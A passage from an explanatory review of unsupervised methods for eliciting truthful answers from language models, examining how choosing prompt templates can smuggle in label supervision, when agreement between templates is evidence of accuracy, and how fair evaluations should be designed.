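The constant doesn't depend on the trained probabilities, so training toward all the templates is the same as training toward their weighted average. If three equally weighted templates assign True probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, training pulls all three toward 0.6. This pushes the third template's answer from False to True whether or not the claim is true.

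A model can also reach perfect agreement across templates by answering True to everything, so training for agreement needs some way to stop before the answers all become the same.

Probes can build in a similar preference. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed a probe called VINC (variance, invariance and negative covariance). It looks for a direction in the activations along which scores vary a lot between questions, stay nearly the same when only the paraphrase changes, and are negatively correlated between the two halves of a contrast pair. The second requirement, which CCS lacks, directly penalizes template sensitivity.

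The penalty would be large for a direction that scores one left-wing statement 2, −2 and 0 under three paraphrases. A direction that scores every left-wing statement 2 and every right-wing statement −2 under all three paraphrases would get no penalty. If the truth direction separates statements less widely, with scores of 1 and −1, the probe would learn political leaning instead of truth.

### When agreement is evidence

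Agreement between templates is good evidence of accuracy if their errors are independent. If each of nine templates is right 70% of the time and their errors on each question are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A template that often agrees with that vote is probably accurate.

Suppose there are ten claims, three of which are popular misconceptions that the model accepts under nine templates. Under a tenth template, perhaps one worded as a request for the literal truth, the model judges all ten claims correctly.

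| Template | Seven ordinary claims | Three misconceptions | Accuracy | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine | right | wrong | 70% | 100% |
| The tenth | right | right | 100% | 70% |

The templates vote nine to one for each misconception, so the majority is wrong on all three. Selection by agreement rejects the only perfect template. Training for consistency would pull its answers toward the others, and a direction in the activations that represents common belief would pass a test for stability across the nine paraphrases. Mutual information doesn't compare templates, but the tenth doesn't score higher for being right, and the others would outscore it if the model were more confident under them or divided its answers more evenly. Perplexity doesn't depend on the answers, so it can't detect the problem either.

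Real errors are probably a mixture of the two kinds. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are misconceptions that the model always accepts, and that on the other 80 each of nine templates is right 90% of the time, independently. Each template is then 72% accurate and the vote is about 80% accurate. Adding more templates of the same kind can't raise the vote's accuracy above 80%. Trusting only the unanimous answers would nearly double the error rate, from about 20% to about 39%, because all nine templates agree on all 20 misconceptions but on only about 31 of the other claims.

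Some evidence suggests that shared errors are common. Hua and colleagues found that the replies to most questions were either all right or all wrong across templates. Those questions include the easy ones, but a vote could have corrected errors on only the few that remained.

To test what happens when more templates are bad, Liao and colleagues used labels to find low-accuracy templates and substituted them for some of the originals.

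| Share of bad templates | Average template | Chosen by agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.95 | 62.20 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 58.45 | 62.07 | 3.62 |
| 50% | 54.90 | 58.98 | 4.08 |
| 80% | 50.93 | 51.45 | 0.52 |

Agreement helped most when half the templates were bad, presumably because avoiding them could help a lot and the good ones still influenced the stand-in labels. The gain almost disappeared when 80% of the templates were bad. The experiment doesn't show how many errors the bad templates shared, which matters as much as how many templates were bad.

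Label-free selection should therefore be better at fixing problems that affect only some templates, because comparing the templates can reveal them. These often include a bias toward one word, a confusing layout or an awkward phrase. A false belief that is common in the training text, or a feature more salient than the intended one, is likely to affect every template.

### What people still supply

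Every one of these methods starts with something a person wrote, and sometimes with more than a template.

| Method | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 20 templates per dataset, some with solved examples, and a list of words that count as each answer |
| Entropy | the template and correctly labeled examples to put in order |
| Perplexity | between 4 and 13 templates per classification task, for language and translation models to paraphrase |
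| Agreement | templates from a public collection |
| The comparison by Yang and colleagues | some templates from a public collection, and corrections to the rest, which GPT-3.5 wrote |

Sorensen and colleagues also looked at a few outputs for each template before scoring it. If the model put most of its probability on irrelevant words such as "I" or "think", they rewrote or replaced the template. They didn't look at the correct answers, but they knew what a sensible answer would look like. They needed this check because their score discards irrelevant words and rescales the remaining probabilities, so it can't penalize a template for failing to get an answer.

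Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone has to write the candidate templates before anyone can measure the uncertainty they cause. Having a language model paraphrase an original template reduces the work, but the question stays the same. If a person asks which of two poems is better but means which one mentions the sun, faithful paraphrases won't mention the sun either.

The candidate templates also have to be versions of the same question. If some were about political leaning and others about factual correctness, selecting by mutual information would favor the question the model answers more confidently, and selecting by agreement would favor the question with more templates. A person has to read the templates first and sort them by question.

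## Is choosing a template a form of supervision?

An experimenter who writes one template and never checks its accuracy has used no labels, while one who tries nine and keeps the most accurate has used the labels needed to compare them, even if the elicitation method itself uses none. Most published work on unsupervised elicitation falls between these cases, and researchers disagree about how much it matters if labels are used to choose a template.

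### Prompts tuned on uncounted labels

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that how the prompt is chosen matters a lot. Researchers had been reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but some had chosen the prompt by its accuracy on a much larger labeled set. Perez and his co-authors call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, researchers must make every decision, including the choice of prompt, using only the handful of examples.

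They tested nine models, from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, on completing 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 prompts for each kind. Five labeled examples served both as worked examples and as the only data for choosing a prompt. They chose prompts in two ways. Cross-validation hides each example in turn, shows the model the other four, and measures how much probability it gives the hidden answer. Minimum description length has the model predict each example from the ones before it.

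Prompts chosen in these ways were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation selected the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. With most of the smaller models, the prompt it selected beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time.

The same problem affected choices other than the prompt. ADAPET, a fine-tuning method, had the best published few-shot results on a set of eight language tasks. It averaged 77.2 when Perez and colleagues chose two of its training settings by validation accuracy, but 73.0 when they used cross-validation on 32 examples, which is lower than two earlier methods it had overtaken. Perez and colleagues also read the code for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, and found that its developers had tuned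 its prompts on 1.28 million labeled images. The developers described the result as zero-shot and credited the prompts with a 5% gain in accuracy.

Perez and colleagues expect the choice to be even harder with no labels at all, but that may not always be true. With the largest GPT-3, Sorensen and colleagues chose by mutual information on unlabeled inputs and got much closer to the best template than Perez and colleagues did. Sorensen's templates varied much more, so there were probably more obviously bad ones to avoid. Hundreds of unlabeled inputs may be more useful than five labeled ones for spotting a template that barely works.

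### The reply

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) reply that an experimenter doesn't have to find the best template. Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), fine-tunes a separate copy of a model with each template on the labeled examples. The copies then jointly label a larger set of unlabeled text, and a final classifier learns from those labels.

PET was tested with 23 templates for each of three tasks: sorting news articles by topic, predicting the star rating of a review, and sorting questions by topic. With 10 or 100 labeled examples, PET with all 23 templates was consistently more accurate than the best single template, and four templates did nearly as well as all 23. In another test, deliberately bad templates, made of random words with random answer words, were added to three good ones. Accuracy stayed almost constant even when more than half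 the templates were bad.

They then entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks with 50 labeled examples each and no public test labels. PET averaged an F1 score of 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-experts. This is good evidence that PET does not need a large validation set, since nobody could tune a template on the test answers.

PET is weaker evidence for unsupervised elicitation because it trains on correct labels, which can make up for a bad template. On news topics with 100 labels, PET did not do much worse when every template was random noise. Without labels, nothing would teach the model the task despite a bad template, and bad templates would contribute bad answers. Schick and Schütze acknowledge that a user can't know in advance how well PET will do on a new task.

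### How much a few bits can change

Using labels to choose a template passes little information from the labels to the classifier. A choice among nine templates conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, however many labels the experimenter looks at, while the correct answers to 1,000 evenly balanced True/False questions contain 1,000 bits. The choice is far too small to encode the answers to individual questions, so if it is supervision, it is a very weak form.

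A few bits of information can have a large effect on accuracy. The clearest example is the sign of a probe, a one-bit choice of which end the experimenter reads as "true". If a probe sorts claims into two groups and gets 30% right under one reading, it gets 70% right under the other. Choosing the sign by coin toss would give an average accuracy of 50%, so all of the probe's apparent skill depends on that bit. The unsupervised method separates the claims, but its output can't be used to tell true claims from false ones until someone labels the groups.

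Farquhar and colleagues had to account for this in their experiment with Alice, the character who dislikes capitalism. Half the texts were about companies, and Alice gave wrong answers only on those. A probe that matched her answers perfectly would be wrong on the texts about companies and right on the rest, and reversing its sign would reverse both results. Either sign would be right on half of the full set, so chance could have determined whether the probe seemed to match Alice's answers or their opposites. They therefore fixed the sign using only the texts about other topics.

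The size of the effect also depends on how much the templates differ in accuracy. If nine templates all give about 70%, using 3.2 bits from labels to choose one barely improves accuracy. If one gives 80% and the rest give 60%, the same 3.2 bits improve accuracy by nearly 18 points over a random choice.

### How many labels a reliable choice takes

With a small labeled set, the most accurate template may just be lucky. Suppose nine templates all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the experimenter tests each on 32 labeled questions. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

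√(0.7 × 0.3 / 32) = 0.081, or 8.1 points.

The highest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.49 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring template will therefore score about 82%, 12 points above average, but fall back to 70% on new questions. The templates would normally be tested on the same 32 questions and make some of the same mistakes, which narrows this gap. If one of any two templates is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the gap is about 8 points.

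Now suppose two templates really do differ by 6 points, which is about one standard deviation across templates for calibrated zero-shot prompting in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. To make the expected difference 1.96 standard errors, the experimenter needs

*n* = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 / 0.06)² ≈ 450

labels for each template if they answer separate sets of questions. If both answer the same questions, and one is right where the other is wrong on a fifth of them, the number is

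*n* = (0.2 − 0.06²) × (1.96 / 0.06)² ≈ 210.

Someone with that many labels could probably do better by training on them. In the 2022 experiments by Burns and colleagues, a supervised probe trained on at most 600 labeled questions per dataset was over 12 points more accurate than CCS. Perez and colleagues also make this point and suggest comparing any method that uses a large validation set with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels.

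Fewer labels can still help. If true accuracies across templates have a standard deviation of 6 points and the measurement errors are independent, choosing a template by its accuracy on 32 labeled examples would gain about 5 of the 9 points that separate the average template from the best. The chosen template's measured accuracy would overstate this gain, putting it at 15 points. With five labels, the same calculation gives 28% of the possible gain, within the 20–40% that Perez and colleagues found on a different task with different scoring.

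The calculation predicts that 40 labels would raise this to 64%, but Perez and colleagues saw no consistent improvement between 5 and 40 examples, possibly because their extra examples also went into the prompt. That may have made the prompts more alike in accuracy, leaving less to gain from choosing among them, or changed which one was best. Either way, the calculation probably overestimates the benefit of small labeled sets.

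### Other places where labels got in

Labels have influenced other choices in this research besides the template. The table lists several, with an upper limit on the information each could carry.

| What labels decided | Where | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of a probe means "true" | Burns and colleagues; Farquhar and colleagues; Canavan and colleagues | 1 bit per probe |
| Which layer's activations to use | Canavan and colleagues, by how well CCS did on GSM8K | 5 bits for a model with 32 layers |
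| The sign and layer of the CCS baseline | Wen and colleagues, by accuracy on each dataset | 6 bits per dataset with 32 layers |
| Which single template to train on | Burns and colleagues, when testing CCS on little data | about 3 bits per model and dataset |
| Which TruthfulQA answers must share a label | Wen and colleagues; Shrivastava and colleagues | 3 bits per question with four answers |

Burns and colleagues chose the probe's sign, which determines which of its two labels means "true", by taking whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test set. A probe that has learned nothing would average about 52% on 400 questions instead of 50%, so this barely inflates its score. The choice matters much more for a probe that has learned something, because users can get the reported accuracy only if they can determine the sign in some other way.

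Labels sometimes help a baseline instead of the method a paper proposes. Wen and colleagues used them to help CCS, which makes its loss to their own method, ICM, more convincing.

Templates taken from earlier work are harder to assess. Burns and colleagues adapted theirs from a public collection written for labeled benchmarks, and nobody can tell how many bits of label information those templates carry. The templates' writers may never have compared their accuracies, or may have dropped some that did badly. Farquhar and colleagues used longer TruthfulQA templates whose history is clearer. Anyone who adopts that wording because it improved answers on TruthfulQA benefits from the benchmark's labels.

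The TruthfulQA consistency rule carries far more information than any of these. Wen and colleagues describe it as the principle that two different answers can't both be true, which requires no labels, but in practice it groups answers by their golden labels. In an example from Shrivastava and colleagues, the question is which is the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule requires them to have the same label. A model that identifies London as a capital can then also reject Saint Petersburg, which isn't a capital and which the model might otherwise have accepted.

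Four answers can be labeled in 16 ways, and the rule leaves two, which removes 3 of the 4 bits of uncertainty. Wen and colleagues had 2,560 training claims. If every question had four answers, the rule could supply up to 1,920 bits, about 600 times as many as choosing among nine templates. The real figure depends on the number of answers per question and on how predictable the labels were. Still, the rule uses labels much more than choosing a template does, and this is easier to miss because the rule looks like logic.

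Wen and colleagues initially found their results "too good to be true" and worried about leaks, so they copied the data into a new file without labels and ran ICM again. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code. Those checks would catch a program that read the labels directly, but not this problem if the new file still recorded which answers belonged together.

In several places, researchers chose not to use labels that could have helped them. Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to stop their ICM run early, when its labels were most accurate. They also did not enforce consistency on test questions, since a user might have only one candidate answer to each. Burns and colleagues used the CCS loss, not accuracy, to choose between runs and between a model's encoder and decoder. These decisions sacrifice little and make the results easier to trust.

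### Writing the question without knowing the answers

Calling every template supervision would make the term too broad. Every method, including a supervised one, needs someone to specify the task, and this doesn't require answers. A person can ask whether a statement is factually correct without knowing whether it is. When the template leaves out the criterion, the method can fail, as ICM did on poems about the sun.

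Schick and Schütze consider the ability to write instructions an advantage because it gives people a way to communicate with a model other than through examples. They hope researchers will stop seeing human involvement in prompts as a drawback. In their experiments, templates phrased as questions did best on average and empty ones did worst, even after fine-tuning on labels, so the instructions contributed something.

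Wen and colleagues built 5,000 pairs of responses and gave a Claude 4 Sonnet base model the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They labeled the pairs with a version of ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they aren't an independent human judgment. Still, one line of description apparently provided much of the guidance that thousands of human labels provided in the comparison.

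Wen and colleagues still want people to write the principles and check how the model interprets them, and the checking brings some supervision back. To check an interpretation, a person judges whether the model labeled particular cases correctly. If the person then rewrites the template and checks again, the cases have become a small labeled set. Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight for the checking, meaning techniques that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

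A useful test is whether the experimenter could justify the wording before seeing any accuracy figures. Asking for factual correctness or a literal reading passes because it states what the experimenter wants. Adding Professor Smith to the prompt passes only if the reason is a general theory about how base models continue text, which uses no labels from the task. If the only reason is that the template scored higher, the experimenter used the labels to choose it, which is a form of supervision.

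Farquhar and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose a template, while Perez and colleagues object that researchers often use labels to choose one. Picking a template at random from a reasonable list would fully address the second objection but not the first, because accuracy would still depend on an arbitrary choice.

### Borrowing supervision from easier tasks

If choosing a template does need labels, they might come from a different task. People can check arithmetic or simple facts, so an experimenter could find the template that works best on those and use it on questions that nobody can check. Perez and colleagues consider this legitimate as long as researchers state the assumption and don't compare the result with methods that lack the extra data.

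Canavan and colleagues tested a related idea with their probe trained on number comparisons. This easy task determines both the probe's direction and its sign, without any labels from the hard task. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe scored 0.87 at detecting malicious sequences of computer commands, on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. No unsupervised method they tried exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. But the same approach scored only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and it also failed on LIAR.

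The idea works for templates only if a template that is good on one task or model is also good on another. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024, *Mind Your Format*) tested this between models, using 19 base models and four text-classification datasets. For each dataset, they compared 30 random templates, each combining an input label, an output label and two separators. They counted a template as carrying over if it was among the ten best in both settings, because the tenth-best template still scored about 90% as high as the best.

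They measure overlap by dividing the number of templates on both top-ten lists by the number on at least one. If two models share five, the overlap is 5/15 = 0.33. Two lists chosen at random from 30 templates would share 3.3 on average, for an overlap of about 0.2. An overlap above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, and only a few pairs of models reached that on any dataset. Overlap was often low between models from the same family too.

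The best templates also changed with the method used to read the model's answer. Voronov and colleagues compared ordinary label probabilities with contextual calibration and with a "channel" method, which scores each label by how probable the input is given that label. The average overlap between the best templates for two of these methods ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 depending on the dataset, and the low end is barely better than chance. Adding more worked examples also changed the ranking. So an experimenter who chooses a template with zero-shot prompting and then uses it for few-shot prompting or calibration may lose much of the benefit, even on the same model and task.

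Schick and Schütze found much better agreement between models than Voronov and colleagues did. The accuracies of their 23 templates had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 between models in all but one case. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Schick and Schütze's templates ranged from no instruction to a clearly worded question, and most models will rank such different templates similarly. Voronov and colleagues compared templates that differed mainly in short labels and spacing. They also avoided relying on rank correlation because it can be high when models agree only about which templates are bad. Fine-tuning on labels may also have increased the agreement that Schick and Schütze found.

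Perez and colleagues found that the prompts with the best test accuracy on one model worked reasonably well on models of similar size, but less well on others.

There is less evidence about transfer between tasks. Voronov and colleagues didn't test it. Schick and Schütze found that four kinds of template ranked in the same order on all three of their tasks. Questions did best, followed by short prompts, templates that added only punctuation, and bare templates. They therefore wrote only questions for RAFT, which seems to have worked well. But the three original tasks involved classifying short texts by topic or rating, and people can do nearly all the RAFT tasks at least moderately well. These results support applying a general habit from easy tasks, such as asking a clear question, to new ones, but they don't show that the best of several similar templates on an easy task will also be the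 best on a task beyond human ability.

Another problem with easy tasks is that people may not make the mistakes on them that they make on hard ones. If a template lets a model follow common belief instead of truth, number comparisons won't reveal it, because people are right about which of two numbers is larger. The labeled tasks would need to include questions where popular opinion is wrong and the experimenter has good evidence of the correct answer.

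### Why nobody would notice a failure

Researchers who have labels can spot a bad template by its low accuracy. If they have none, they may not notice that a method has found political leaning instead of truth, because its answers can still be confident and consistent with each other.

A method's confidence is a poor guide even to whether a question has a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of mathematics and political opinions, and measured what share of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. A method that was confident about mathematics and neutral about politics would score near 100%, and one that gave both kinds of claim the same range of scores would get 50%. No unsupervised method reached 60%, and neither did the methods trained on easy tasks.

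On RAFT, Schick and Schütze checked whether a classifier gave every unlabeled input the same answer, which usually means that training has failed. This happened on a task about which studies to include in a research review. But 49 of the 50 labeled examples also had the same label, so giving nearly every input the same answer could have been correct, and they left the classifier as it was. Its F1 score was 49.3, slightly above the human score of 46.8, on a task where people did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

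Spot checks are less useful when the important cases are rare. Suppose one in a hundred of an AI system's actions is unlawful, and a bad template makes the method label all of them lawful. A reviewer who checks 50 random actions, and recognizes every unlawful one, has about a 60% chance of finding none. The reviewer would need to check about 300 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. No number of checks is enough if the reviewer can't recognize unlawful actions, which is the situation unsupervised elicitation is meant for.

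Canavan and colleagues worry that a method validated only on benchmarks such as GSM8K would look reliable until it failed badly in use, a threat they call silent failure. A template chosen on those benchmarks has the same weakness, because its good score gives little information about the conditions in which it would fail.

### What a fair evaluation would do

Researchers can use labels to measure accuracy without using them to choose the method. The simplest way is to write the templates before measuring anything and keep all of them, including those that perform badly. Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered and how the researchers chose between them. They also recommend counting each labeled example that influenced any decision and running the final test only once if possible. Keeping the test labels private, as RAFT does, makes this easier to enforce.

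Every method should then get the same templates. Voronov and colleagues tested z-ICL, a published method that finds similar texts and uses them, with random labels, as worked examples. Averaged over ten templates, it usually did worse than randomly chosen examples with their correct labels. They note that their setup differed from the original, but a favorable template may have accounted for some of the published gain. In unsupervised elicitation, the zero-shot baseline should have the same wording and answer tokens as the method it is compared with. Anyone who finds a formatting error, such as the trailing space in the ICM prompts, should correct it for every method and rerun them all.

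Voronov and colleagues accept comparing methods either by combining results over several templates or by giving each method its own best template. Only the first approach suits unsupervised elicitation, because finding each method's best template takes labels. The second is still useful as a ceiling if the report identifies it as one. Canavan and colleagues similarly bar their methods from using correct labels, the share of true claims or the identity of a distracting feature during training, and they use separate supervised ceilings to measure how much accuracy is lost without this information.

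A report should also give the standard deviation and the worst result, not just the average over templates, since a user without labels could end up with any of the templates. Nine templates are enough for a rough picture, but if their accuracies follow a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation will be uncertain by about 25%. If the method combines templates, the report should give that result separately, because comparing it with a single-template baseline would credit the method with a gain that the baseline could also have had. In tests by Voronov and colleagues, averaging the probabilities from five templates raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on film reviews from 83% to 95% and lowered the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.

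Finally, experimenters should list each use of labels separately, along with the result they get without it. For a probe, they should report the accuracy with the sign chosen from labels and with the sign chosen by a label-free rule, even if that rule sometimes gets the sign wrong. They should choose the layer using the unsupervised loss or a different dataset. For TruthfulQA, they should rerun the search with a consistency rule that someone could write without seeing the answer key.
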